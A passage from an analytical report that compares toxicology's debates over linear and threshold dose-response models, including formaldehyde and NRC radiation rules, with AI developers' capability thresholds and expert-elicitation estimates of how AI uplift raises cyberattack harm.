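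Variation in people's thresholds does lead to a straight line if other causes have already pushed some people past theirs. Others will then be just short of their thresholds, and a small extra dose pushes a number of them past, roughly in proportion to its size. This makes the argument for a straight line hard to reject for common diseases with many causes, unless the chemical's effect is unrelated to those causes.

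EPA built much of this reasoning into its 2005 cancer guidelines. According to OEHHA (2026), California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment, assessors should use a straight line for chemicals that react with DNA and directly cause mutations. They should also use one when people's existing exposures, together with other agents that work the same way, already put them on the rising part of the curve, and by default when assessors do not know how the chemical causes cancer.

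Some of the best human evidence on low doses comes from INWORKS, a study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) compared the workers' recorded doses with their later causes of death, and estimated that the death rate from solid cancers rises by 52% for each 1,000 milligray, with a 90% interval from 27% to 77%. (For the gamma rays and X-rays these workers mostly received, a milligray equals a millisievert.) Including only doses below 100 milligray roughly doubled the estimated slope but also widened its interval. If there were a threshold near 100 milligray, the slope below it should have disappeared.

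### Why it might not

Cells repair most damage to their DNA, and many cells with damage they cannot repair die before becoming cancerous. Cancer risk therefore may not rise in proportion to dose, even when DNA damage does. Cohen and Ellwein argued this in *Cell Proliferation in Carcinogenesis* (1990), partly using evidence on the chemical tested in the megamouse study. The amount of the chemical bound to DNA rose in proportion to the dose in both the liver and the bladder, but bladder tumours became common only at doses high enough to also make cells divide faster. Faster division gives damaged DNA more chances to become a permanent mutation.

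Bailey, Reddy and colleagues studied still lower risks in *Nonlinear Cancer Response at Ultralow Dose* (2009), using 40,800 trout, which are much cheaper to keep than mice. They gave the fish a potent carcinogen found in smoke and soot. At lower doses, damage to liver DNA fell roughly in proportion to the dose, but liver tumours fell much faster. By their estimate, the dose that causes one liver cancer in a million was 500 to 1,500 times higher than a straight line would give. They still had to extrapolate from the lowest tumour rate they could measure down to one in a million, and trout are distant relatives of people. Even so, this is strong evidence that a chemical can damage DNA at every dose without tumour rates being proportional to dose.

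Some chemicals cause cancer in animals only through a mechanism that small doses do not trigger. At very high doses, the sweetener saccharin forms particles in rats' urine that injure the bladder lining, and tumours sometimes develop as the lining repeatedly grows back. People's urine is different, and they eat far less saccharin, so the US government removed it from its list of suspected carcinogens in 2000. Before using a threshold for such a chemical, toxicologists have to establish its *mode of action*, the sequence of biological changes through which it causes tumours, and show that it does not cause them in any other way.

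Supporters of hormesis go further than those who argue for a threshold, claiming that small doses are beneficial. In 1984, Olivieri, Bodycote and Wolff found that X-rays caused fewer chromosome breaks than expected in human white blood cells that had already received a much smaller dose of radiation. This is good evidence that cells adapt, but it does not show that people who receive small doses get fewer cancers. In 2015, petitioners asked the NRC to base its rules on hormesis, double the annual limit for workers and raise the limit for the public to the same level. The NRC refused in 2021 because it found no compelling evidence for using hormesis in radiation protection and no support for this use among the main scientific advisory bodies.

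Critics of the linear model also dispute the worker studies. The INWORKS slope implies that 20 milligray raises the death rate from solid cancers by only about 1%. Differences in smoking could produce an effect that small, and the researchers had no individual smoking records. But leaving out lung cancer changed the result little, so smoking probably does not explain most of the effect. The records also omitted medical X-rays, and measurements from the industry's early decades were poor. Studies of Japanese atomic bomb survivors have the advantage of higher doses. According to the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body whose advice the NRC quotes, the survivors' cancer risk is proportional to dose down to about 100 milligray. Below that, chance and small biases increasingly obscure any effect.

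Finally, regulators can use the linear model to justify spending large sums on tiny reductions, because a very small risk multiplied by a large population gives a substantial number of deaths. For the invented chemical, the straight line gives 5,000 cases in 100 million people and the curve gives one. If a rule that prevented them all cost a billion dollars, each case avoided would cost $200,000 according to the straight line and a billion dollars according to the curve. Two people who valued lives and money in exactly the same way could therefore disagree completely about the rule because they used different models.

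The evidence against a radiation threshold anywhere near 100 millisieverts is fairly strong. For chemicals, whether a threshold exists depends on the mechanism, which toxicologists often don't know. In practice, much of the dispute is about how well they must understand a mechanism before they stop assuming that risk falls in a straight line with dose.

### Formaldehyde and the 0.3 ppm threshold

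Manufacturers use formaldehyde, a gas, in adhesives, wood products and many other goods. It irritates the eyes, nose and throat within minutes. In 2024, EPA's central programme for assessing chemicals, which the agency has since ended, concluded that breathing formaldehyde causes two kinds of cancer in the nose and throat, as well as myeloid leukaemia. The programme assumed that cancer risk rises in a straight line with exposure, and estimated that each microgram per cubic metre breathed over a lifetime adds a risk of about 1 in 100,000.

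In December 2025, EPA proposed to stop using that estimate when it regulates formaldehyde under the main US law on industrial chemicals. The draft instead uses a point of departure of 0.3 parts per million (ppm), based on irritation in human volunteers. EPA (2025) argued that irritation is the most sensitive effect, so protecting people against it will also protect them against cancer. The agency said it was following its scientific advisers, who had criticized its reliance on the central programme's figures. It also said the draft needed no further peer review.

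There is a serious argument that formaldehyde causes nasal cancer only above a threshold concentration. Kerns and colleagues reported in 1983 that about 44% of rats developed nasal cancers when they breathed 14.3 ppm for up to two years. A straight line from that result to zero would give 17% at 5.6 ppm, but only about 1% of rats developed the cancers at that concentration, and none did at 2 ppm. One explanation is that high concentrations kill cells in the lining of the nose and make the surviving cells divide rapidly, as saccharin does in the rat bladder. If the cancers depend on this injury, and people feel irritation at concentrations too low to cause it, then preventing irritation should also prevent the cancers.

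OEHHA objected in January 2026 that cell death is only part of the mechanism. Formaldehyde also damages DNA directly, which laboratories have observed in bacteria, plants, insects and human cells. EPA's 2024 assessment had concluded that direct mutation and repeated regrowth probably both contribute to nasal cancers. EPA's scientific advisers were divided, with a minority accepting that mutation contributes to cancer of the upper throat. Nobody has established the mechanism for myeloid leukaemia. Either the DNA damage or the unknown mechanism would be a reason to use a straight line under the 2005 guidelines.

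OEHHA also argued that a result for brief exposures cannot determine a risk that builds up over years. On the 2024 straight line, breathing 0.3 ppm (about 370 micrograms per cubic metre) for a lifetime would add a cancer risk of about 4 in 1,000. Workers' risk would be considerably lower, because they do not breathe workplace air all day from birth, but still well above zero. The draft contains no such estimate, although the guidelines allow assessors to present results from more than one approach when scientists disagree. Publishing both results would have shown how much the estimated risk depends on the choice of curve.

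EPA also proposed to reduce the factor for differences among people from 3 to 1. Under this law, the agency divides the point of departure by people's exposure and compares that margin with the safety factor. A worker who breathes 0.15 ppm has a margin of 0.3 ÷ 0.15 = 2, which is too small if the factor is 3 but acceptable if it is 1.

The argument for a factor of 1 is that the volunteers already included sensitive people. One of the main studies had 41 healthy adults aged 20 to 40, about half of them classed as hypersensitive. But OEHHA pointed out that the researchers had identified these people by their reaction to carbon dioxide, not formaldehyde. OEHHA also cited a study that found more nose and throat irritation among adults and children exposed to more than about 0.065 ppm, less than a quarter of EPA's figure. The World Health Organization had used two of the same volunteer studies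 and applied a factor of 5. Dividing 0.3 ppm by 5 gives 0.06 ppm, just below the level in the study OEHHA cited.

The reduction to 1 is harder to defend than the threshold. Someone can believe that formaldehyde causes cancer only after it injures the nose and still doubt that results from 41 healthy adults apply to children, older people and people with asthma.

EPA kept its finding that formaldehyde poses an unreasonable risk to health and continued to prepare a rule to reduce that risk. However, the draft's new calculations would remove the finding for workers' short-term inhalation in several uses, including lawn and garden products, recycling and laboratory chemicals, according to *U.S. EPA Seeks Public Comment on Updated Draft Formaldehyde Risk Calculation Memorandum*, a summary by the consultancy ALL4.

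The comment period closed on 2 February 2026. In September, EPA's page on formaldehyde still listed the December 2025 memorandum as a draft. EPA does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026, so its December 2024 evaluation is still the latest final one.

### Radiation without "as low as reasonably achievable"

US radiation rules limit the dose that people may receive, which for workers is 50 millisieverts a year. They also require operators of nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories to keep doses below the limits "as low as is reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA. ALARA follows naturally from the linear model, because if every dose carries some risk, there is a reason to reduce even a permitted dose.

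In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reconsider the linear model and ALARA. According to the American Institute of Physics, the order described them as lacking a "sound scientific basis" and producing irrational results, such as protection against radiation below natural levels. The order also directed the NRC to consider fixed limits based on a threshold dose, below which no harm occurs. Such limits already exist for injuries that do have a threshold, such as skin burns.

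In July 2026, the NRC proposed to remove ALARA but keep the linear model. NRC officials found no scientific consensus that a threshold for cancer exists. They cited a 2020 review that concluded any threshold would be no higher than 10 millisieverts. This is a fifth of a worker's annual limit, so limits based on it could have been stricter than the present ones. The officials also found no alternative model with broad scientific support that the agency could use in regulation.

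The NRC objects to how operators and inspectors have applied ALARA. The principle requires only *reasonable* reductions, but the commission says that in practice people came to expect any available reduction, whatever its cost. Operators differ widely in how much they will spend, and many spend far more than the NRC's own guidance would justify. That guidance values avoiding a total of 10 millisieverts, across any number of people, at about $5,200. If new shielding spared each of 1,000 workers 0.01 millisieverts, it would avoid 10 millisieverts in total and so be worth about $5,200. A plant that spent $50,000 on it would be spending nearly ten times what it was worth, even if the linear model were exactly right.

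One can therefore accept the linear model and still reject endless reductions in dose. The model gives the size of a small risk, but someone still has to decide how much to spend on reducing it. The NRC could have kept ALARA and enforced its own figure as a stopping point. It concluded that merely clarifying what ALARA means would not solve the problem for long.

The commission proposes replacing ALARA with a "graded approach", which would require operators to take stronger precautions as doses rise past set levels towards the limit. Operators could continue their current programmes, but the rules would no longer impose a general duty to reduce doses as far as is reasonable. The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save the industry about $9.5 million a year, and regulators a smaller amount. These savings are modest for a change that its supporters connect with a large expansion of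 nuclear power, although the estimate excludes benefits that the commission could not quantify.

In its press release, the NRC (2026) said that existing dose limits are well below the levels associated with known health effects. This is reasonable for the public limit of 1 millisievert a year, but much less convincing for the worker limit of 50. A worker who received the limit every year for 40 years would accumulate 2,000 millisieverts. At 5 percentage points per 1,000 millisieverts, the linear model predicts that this would raise the worker's risk of dying of cancer by about 10 percentage points. INWORKS found an association between dose and cancer deaths even below 100 millisieverts, a total that a worker at the limit would reach in two years. Actual doses are usually far lower, partly because ALARA has required operators to reduce them.

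The NRC's proposal would also let workers exceed some annual limits if their doses over several years stayed within a set total, and let operators apply for higher public limits case by case. It would raise the dose limits for radioactive releases from plants, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) warns that people who live near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses. Their doses will depend largely on whether operators keep up precautions that the rules would no longer require. The NRC expects industry practice to help keep doses down, according to McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026). The Energy Department, which regulates its own reactors, has already dropped ALARA.

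The executive order required final rules within 18 months, by 23 November 2026. In March, NRC officials said they were on course to meet that deadline (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). The schedule for the radiation rule has since slipped. In July, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, listed the final version for 31 December. By September, after the public comment period had closed, it listed the final version for 17 February 2027. On that schedule, ALARA is still part of the NRC's rules in December 2026.

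## Whether AI assistance has a safe level

AI developers' capability thresholds work much like a threshold model for a chemical, in that a developer's policy requires no special safeguards below the threshold. In the policies METR surveyed, OpenAI reserves its High level for abilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. Google DeepMind sets its critical levels at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause such harm.

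Developers do not claim that the risk below these levels is zero, so reading them as a threshold model is this report's interpretation. But a policy that requires action only for a "significant" increase in risk treats smaller increases as if they were zero. Policies often leave unclear how large an increase they allow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only one threshold in Anthropic's earlier policy, the one for automated AI research, included numbers. According to GovAI, frameworks like Anthropic's have nevertheless influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

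### Harms that need every step to succeed

Thresholds make the most sense for harms that require success at every one of several difficult steps. Suppose 10,000 people attempt an attack that has six independent, equally difficult steps. These figures, like the others in this section's examples, are invented.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all six | Expected successes among 10,000 people |
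|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in a million | 0.01 |
| 20% | 64 in a million | 0.64 |
| 50% | 1.6% | 156 |
| 90% | 53% | 5,314 |

If AI doubles the chance of success at each of the six steps from 10% to 20%, the overall chance rises 64-fold, but the expected number of successes is still below one. If AI instead made one step certain and left the other five at 10%, the overall chance would rise less, to 1 in 100,000. A developer could reasonably concentrate its safeguards on models that make most of the steps achievable.

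In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, AI seemed to help with the intermediate steps but not with completing the core tasks. The trial was small, but it gives this argument some support.

*Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception* (Rhomberg, Goodman and colleagues, 2011) similarly argues that, for harms other than cancer, poisoning requires several changes in the body, each with its own threshold, and that the body resists small disturbances. For example, nobody expects a millionth of a gram of aspirin to cause internal bleeding in even a few people. Defences against cyberattacks may also have thresholds, if a slightly better attack still fails against the same security checks.

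### A small uplift among many attackers

The six-step calculation treats all 10,000 people as equally able, but some are much closer to success than others, and a small uplift matters most for them.

Suppose instead that would-be attackers' skill follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Anyone whose skill is above a certain bar can cause the harm. AI raises everyone's skill by the same amount, called the uplift. For a very difficult harm, with the bar at 4, 0.0032% of attackers are capable without AI. An uplift of half a standard deviation raises this to 0.023%, about 7 times as many. For an easier harm, with the bar at 1, the same uplift raises the capable share from 16% to 31%, about twice as many.

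| Uplift, in standard deviations | Expected number capable out of 10,000, bar at 4 | Expected number capable out of 10,000, bar at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 1,587 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 1,841 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3,085 |
| 1 | 13.5 | 5,000 |

Among 10,000 people, an uplift of 0.5 adds about 2 capable attackers when the bar is at 4 and about 1,500 when it is at 1. If every capable person attacks once, the harder attack would have to be about 750 times as damaging as the easier one for the uplift to add the same expected harm in both cases. That is possible if the harder attack is a mass killing and the easier one is a theft from a small firm. The uplift also raises the chance that at least one person can carry out the harder attack, from 27% to 90%.

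Even an uplift of 0.1, which makes almost no difference to almost everyone, is not safe in this example. With the bar at 4, it adds an expected 0.16 capable attackers. If each killed 1,000 people, that would be about 160 expected deaths.

### Why personal thresholds do not protect a population

Each attacker in this example has a threshold but, as with a chemical, the population does not, because an uplift of any size could bring someone up to the bar. To reach the bar at 4, someone with a skill of 1 needs an uplift of 3, while someone with a skill of 3.95 needs only 0.05.

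Chiu and Slob (2015), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects*, distinguish individual from population dose responses as one of the four principles behind their method for assessing chemicals. At a 2007 workshop on low doses, almost all of the 17 experts preferred a straight line without a threshold as the default for both cancer and other harms. According to the *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report* by White, Cote and colleagues (2008), they considered this compatible with individuals having thresholds. A small minority had reservations because the body can repair some damage. Burke, Dominici and colleagues (2009), in *Linear Low-Dose Extrapolation for Non-Cancer Responses*, defended the workshop's conclusions against Rhomberg's criticism, arguing that the choice of curve should depend on how people vary as well as on how a chemical acts.

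A real group of attackers is finite, so it may contain nobody who is just short of the bar. In the example, there is only about a 15% chance that any of the 10,000 people is less than 0.1 short of the bar at 4. But an assessor does not know who the attackers are, so they have to count that 15% chance as a risk.

With the bar at 4 and an uplift of 0.5, everyone who newly becomes capable already had a skill of at least 3.5, so a trial of ordinary novices would miss them. Yet *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that developers' thresholds often don't make clear whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. Some do, such as Microsoft's medium level, which is for models that give an expert some help with a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat.

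Small uplifts can also accumulate. Suppose a developer releases five models in a row, each adding 0.1 to attackers' skill. The developer would act only if a model doubled the number of capable attackers compared with its predecessor. With the bar at 4, each model increases that number by about half, so none would trigger action, but the five together increase it sevenfold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that comparing new models with earlier AI can gradually normalize intolerable risks in this way.

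A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's 2021 tools, avoids the problem. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

### When added risk is proportional to uplift

For the easier harm, where the bar is at 1, the number of added attackers is roughly proportional to the uplift. Increasing the uplift tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, multiplies the number of added capable attackers by about 13 when the bar is at 1 and by about 80 when it is at 4.

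An uplift makes people capable if their skill was below the bar by no more than the size of the uplift. Near a skill of 1, people are spread fairly evenly, so doubling the uplift roughly doubles the number of people it makes capable. Near 4, there are very few people, but their number rises steeply towards the middle of the distribution, so each further increase in uplift adds more people than the last.

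Cybercrime is probably closer to the easier case. Many people already carry out successful attacks, so AI adds to a process already under way. This is also the main argument for a straight line in toxicology. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a criminal group that uses AI to collect email addresses, write malware and compose convincing messages to small firms. The group could already carry out such attacks, and AI makes them more frequent and more likely to succeed. An assessor could estimate the harm a small uplift adds by comparing uplift with recorded attacks over time, allowing for changes in defences and reporting.

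Proportionality requires more than a large number of existing cases. Rhomberg and colleagues list the conditions for a chemical, and these carry over fairly well to AI. The existing cases must arise through the same process as the added ones, some people must be only slightly below the point of harm, and even a small exposure must move them towards it. The last condition could fail for AI if a model only repeats what skilled attackers already know. Such a model may help beginners a great deal without enabling anyone to cause a harm that requires high skill. In the example, suppose the model adds 0.5 only for people with a skill below 2. None of them would get past 2.5, so the number who could cause the harder harm would not change, and that amount of help would truly be below a threshold.

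A model that can carry out the attack by itself also produces something like a threshold. A person's skill then hardly matters, and anyone who can get the model to do it becomes a capable attacker. In the harder case, the number of capable attackers could jump from 0.32 to nearly 10,000. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity describes this kind of ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, explains that Astra reached this level because, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

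A capability threshold works better for a model that replaces an attacker's skill than for one that adds to it. For a model that only adds to skill, a developer would need to know how many people already have almost enough skill to carry out an attack.

### What a record of no attacks can tell us

Some of the worst harms have almost no past cases to count. Suppose 10,000 people have wanted to cause a particular catastrophe and none has succeeded. Even if every capable person would have succeeded, the capable share could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. A share that high would put the bar at 3.43, but the bar could also be at 5 or higher. With an uplift of 0.5, the expected number of capable people would be about 17 if the bar is at 3.43 and 0.03 if it is at 5. A record of no attacks is therefore compatible with forecasts that differ by a factor of 500.

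The result also depends on assuming a bell curve. A *logistic distribution* looks similar but has more people at the extremes. With the same average and standard deviation, it gives these results for an uplift of 0.5.

| Distribution of skill | Capable share, bar at 1 | Expected number capable out of 10,000, bar at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 16% rising to 31% | 0.32 rising to 2.3 |
| Logistic | 14% rising to 29% | 7.1 rising to 17 |

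For the easier harm, the two distributions give almost the same results. For the harder one, the logistic distribution gives 22 times as many people who are capable without AI as the other distribution does. Under the logistic distribution, AI multiplies the number of capable people by only 2.5, rather than 7, but adds more of them in total. Surveying ordinary computer users or biology students would hardly help to distinguish the two distributions, which differ mainly at the extremes, where there are very few people.

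Toxicologists have the same difficulty with people's sensitivity to chemicals. Crump, Chiu and Subramaniam (2009), in *Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk*, compared two distributions that agreed closely over most of the observable range. At a dose where one gave a risk of 1 in 100,000, the other gave 1 in 100. They also fitted three distributions to 198 datasets on human variation. The lognormal distribution, which toxicologists usually assume, fitted best in only 38, though the differences in fit were mostly very small.

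Even if skill is the sum of many separate abilities, and so tends towards a normal distribution, the bell curve is least accurate at the extremes. In one of Crump and colleagues' examples, which multiplies ten factors and so adds their logarithms, the usual approximation gives a risk of 1 in 100 million when the true risk is 1 in 100,000.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, accept that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range rather than a clear line. They still recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety, and comparing "minimal" and "substantial" increases in risk with an appropriate base case. This is sensible, but a record of no attacks doesn't provide that base case. The 7-fold increase in the example depends entirely on an assumption about where the bar is.

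### Extrapolating to stronger models

Toxicologists mostly extrapolate from large doses to small ones, while AI assessors mostly extrapolate from the models they have tested to stronger ones. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must define at least one level of risk that their model has not yet reached, so they have to describe a danger beyond the range of their own data.

When toxicologists extrapolate down to doses below those tested, they know that the extra risk at zero dose is zero. If a larger dose is never safer than a smaller one, the extra risk at these low doses must lie between zero and the extra risk at the lowest dose tested. For an AI model stronger than any tested, the success rate could lie anywhere between the latest result and 100%.

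In the invented trial from the section on fitting curves, the success rate rose from 5% without AI to 30% with a model that scored 160 on a capability index. At least two S-shaped curves pass within two percentage points of the results for all four models tested. One levels off at 45%, perhaps because many people lack the manual skill to succeed, and the other rises to 100%.

| Model's score | Curve that levels off at 45% | Curve that continues to 100% |
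|---|---|---|
| 120 | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| 160 (highest tested) | 30% | 32% |
| 170 | 40% | 58% |
| 180 | 44% | 81% |

The choice of curve makes almost no difference to the estimate for a model weaker than any in the trial, but it changes the estimate by 37 percentage points for a model that scores 180. Researchers could reduce this gap by studying why people fail. If most failures come from poor manual skill that advice cannot fix, the lower curve is more believable. But a later model might guide people through the work by video or control laboratory equipment itself, and results from models that could only give written advice would then be a poor basis for estimating its effect.

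Extrapolating downward is less reliable than it looks from the first row. Toxicologists argue about low doses because a difference of a tenth of a percentage point affects many people when millions are exposed. Still, they at least know which assumptions are cautious.

When the true curve bends upward, the linear no-threshold model errs on the side of caution by overestimating risk below the measured dose, but it underestimates risk above that dose. In the skill example with the bar at 4, an uplift of 1 adds about 13 capable attackers out of 10,000. An assessor who measured this and drew a straight line down to zero would predict 1.3 extra attackers at an uplift of 0.1, which is eight times the true figure of 0.16. An assessor who instead measured 0.16 at an uplift of 0.1 and extended the line upward would predict 1.6 at an uplift of 1, which is one eighth of the true figure.

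A steeper curve would be a more cautious default, but nobody can be sure that any curve is steep enough. The only assumption that cannot underestimate the risk is that an untested model would enable every attacker to succeed. This assumption is useless as an estimate, but it can work as a temporary rule while tests continue.

OpenAI applied a milder version of this rule to Astra. In August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical abilities in cybersecurity, so it paused some work and slowed the model down, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. After further tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, so acting before the evidence was complete turned out to be right. Such caution also requires more computing power. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin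 (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

The pace of progress also affects how far assessors have to extrapolate. Anthropic treats its threshold for automated AI research as met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects progress at double the previous rate. In its policy's example, a year of more computing power and better methods would normally be equivalent to a 9-fold increase in scale. Progress at double the rate would make this 81-fold. A developer that planned its tests around the usual pace would underestimate the year's increase by a factor of 9. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show whether a model has passed a threshold.

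Medical researchers also have to extrapolate upward when they first give a new drug to people. They start with a small dose, raise it in steps and check for harm before each increase. AI developers could similarly raise the capability of their models in small steps, releasing each model first to a few users and then to more. But a volunteer in a drug trial usually reacts within hours or days, whereas someone who misuses a model might take months to prepare an attack. By then, the developer may have released several stronger models.

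## Drawing a curve from AI benchmark scores to harm by expert judgement

The previous section's curves for untested models were invented, because nobody has a record of how much harm attackers cause at each level of AI capability. Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI have tried to estimate this using expert elicitation, a structured way of getting numerical estimates and ranges from specialists. They use an AI benchmark score in place of a toxicologist's dose and ask cybersecurity experts to estimate the response. This appears to be the closest published work to a dose-response curve for AI.

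### Five tasks in two hours

The first attempt was *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, March 2025), a pilot that covered one step of one kind of cyberattack. In its scenario, a criminal group has already tricked its way into a large American company with a targeted email and now has to write malicious software and get it running on the company's systems. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated the group's chance of success at this step at 25% without AI.

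The dose was the hardest task an AI model could solve in Cybench, a benchmark of 40 exercises in which the solver breaks into a program or decodes a file to find a hidden piece of text. Human teams had competed on the same exercises, so the fastest team's time serves as a measure of each one's difficulty. Murray and colleagues picked five exercises, with fastest times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked the experts to suppose that a model could solve it but nothing harder, and to estimate the criminals' chance of success with full access to that model. An expert can more easily picture how a model that gets past a web firewall might help a criminal than how a model that scores 62% might.

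The experts had 15 minutes per task. They spent half of that time reading about the task and writing down a first estimate, then discussed the task in one of two groups and revised their estimates. Murray and colleagues invited twenty people, and nine took part. Seven answered every question, but two of those seven misunderstood what they were asked, and the researchers excluded their answers. That left seven estimates for each of the two easiest tasks and five for each of the others. The averages below come from the published answers.

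| Hardest task the model can solve (time of the fastest human team) | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of the time raised the criminals' chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. None of the experts' final answers for the hardest task fell within that last range. Two experts said 38%, two said 70% and one said 75%. The published range describes uncertainty about the average of these two opposed views.

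Opinions split by discussion group. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves such difficult puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B argued that real malware development is messier than these isolated puzzles and that few criminals know how to use AI well. One member of group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to consider how closely a task resembled a real network instead of how hard it was. Another cut an estimate from 75% to 30% after hearing the others.

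Toxicologists face a similar problem when they give a chemical to pregnant rats. Pups from one litter resemble one another, so toxicologists count litters rather than pups. By that method, the pilot had a sample size of two. The experts also saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some said afterwards that the order had raised their estimates slightly.

Murray and colleagues sensibly concluded that building more exercises of the same kind would not resolve the split, because the experts disagreed more about what the exercises show than about what AI could do.

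### The six-step method

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) extended the idea from one step of an attack to total yearly harm. The method has six steps.

1. Researchers choose scenarios, each of which combines a kind of attacker, a kind of target and a way of attacking. For cyberattacks, their categories gave 560 combinations, so they kept a few that are common, plausible and likely to change with AI.
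2. They break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They then divide the chance of success into the stages of an attack.
3. They estimate every factor for a world without useful AI, from crime statistics and past cases, and ask an expert to review the result. To test the review, they once sent an expert twelve probabilities after falsifying three of them. The expert objected to all three.
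4. They choose an AI benchmark to stand for the dose in each factor.
5. Experts estimate each factor at about five levels of difficulty. They give a lowest plausible value, a highest one, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. They discuss the answers and revise them, but need not agree.
6. A computer combines the estimates by *Monte Carlo simulation*, which means repeating a calculation many times with randomly drawn values.

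In each repetition, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values together. Mixing values from different experts would change the result. Suppose one expert expects 10 attackers who make 100 attempts each, and another expects 40 attackers who make 400 each. Their totals are 1,000 and 16,000 attempts, which average 8,500. If the computer picked an expert separately for each factor, it would often pair one expert's high figure with the other's low one, and the average would be only 25 × 250 = 6,250.

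The third step provides something like a toxicologist's control group, although researchers reconstruct it from records instead of observing it alongside the dosed groups. The fifth step provides the curve. Vaccaro and colleagues propose fitting a regression to measured uplift, whereas every point above the baseline on this curve is an expert judgement.

### A ransomware gang, with and without AI

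Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They describe one in full. Gangs of about ten people break into firms with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in software that faces the internet. They steal the firm's data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. Without AI, the annual harm is roughly

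10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million.

Murray and colleagues estimated each number separately. For the number of gangs, they started with about 200 groups of this size worldwide and assumed that 40% attack firms like these, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw, which leaves about 10. For the number of attempts, three rough calculations gave 150, 350 and 400, and they settled on 200. They got the success rate of 6.4% by multiplying the chances of success at nine stages, from 50% for getting malicious code to run to 90% for collecting the data. The damage is mostly the cost of recovery, about $650,000, because only about 30% of victims pay the ransom.

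These are the best guesses, and the ranges around them are wide. There might be 1 such gang or 40.

Murray and colleagues needed thousands of answers to estimate the effect of AI on all nine scenarios, far more than they could ask of people, so they had a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five security specialists with different backgrounds. The table gives these simulated experts' most likely values for the ransomware scenario. "Saturated" means a model that can solve the hardest tasks the researchers used from Cybench and from BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The last row is the product of the other rows, calculated here for illustration.

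| Factor | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Annual harm | $102 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |

Each factor increases by at most about 2.2 times, but together they raise the harm almost sixfold. A developer who looked only at the chance of success would miss more than half of that increase.

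Multiplying the most likely values gives only a rough estimate because it ignores the ranges. In the full simulation, the 90% range for annual harm runs from about $9 million to $1.7 billion with the AI of October 2025, and from $30 million to $2.9 billion at saturation. The two ranges largely overlap. Much of their width comes from uncertainty about how many gangs there are and how often they attack, which affects both estimates, so the overlap doesn't mean the experts doubted that stronger AI adds harm. But the ranges are too wide for the curve to give a dependable dollar figure.

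### People and simulated experts disagree tenfold

The nine scenarios range from amateurs who redirect a company's invoices to a leading state that steals weapons designs. In seven of them, the AI of October 2025 increased the estimated harm, and the increase was largest for the amateurs. The estimates were higher still at saturation. Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether AI helps weak or strong attackers more, and none of the four factors drove the increase in every scenario.

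Human experts gave estimates for only the ransomware scenario for small firms. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. Each had to give 50 sets of estimates, for ten factors at five levels of difficulty. The other eight scenarios use Claude's estimates, which one human expert checked for implausible values.

On questions that both groups answered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These errors multiply, so if two factors are each 70% too low, their product is about 11 times too low. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total harm did differ by more than tenfold.

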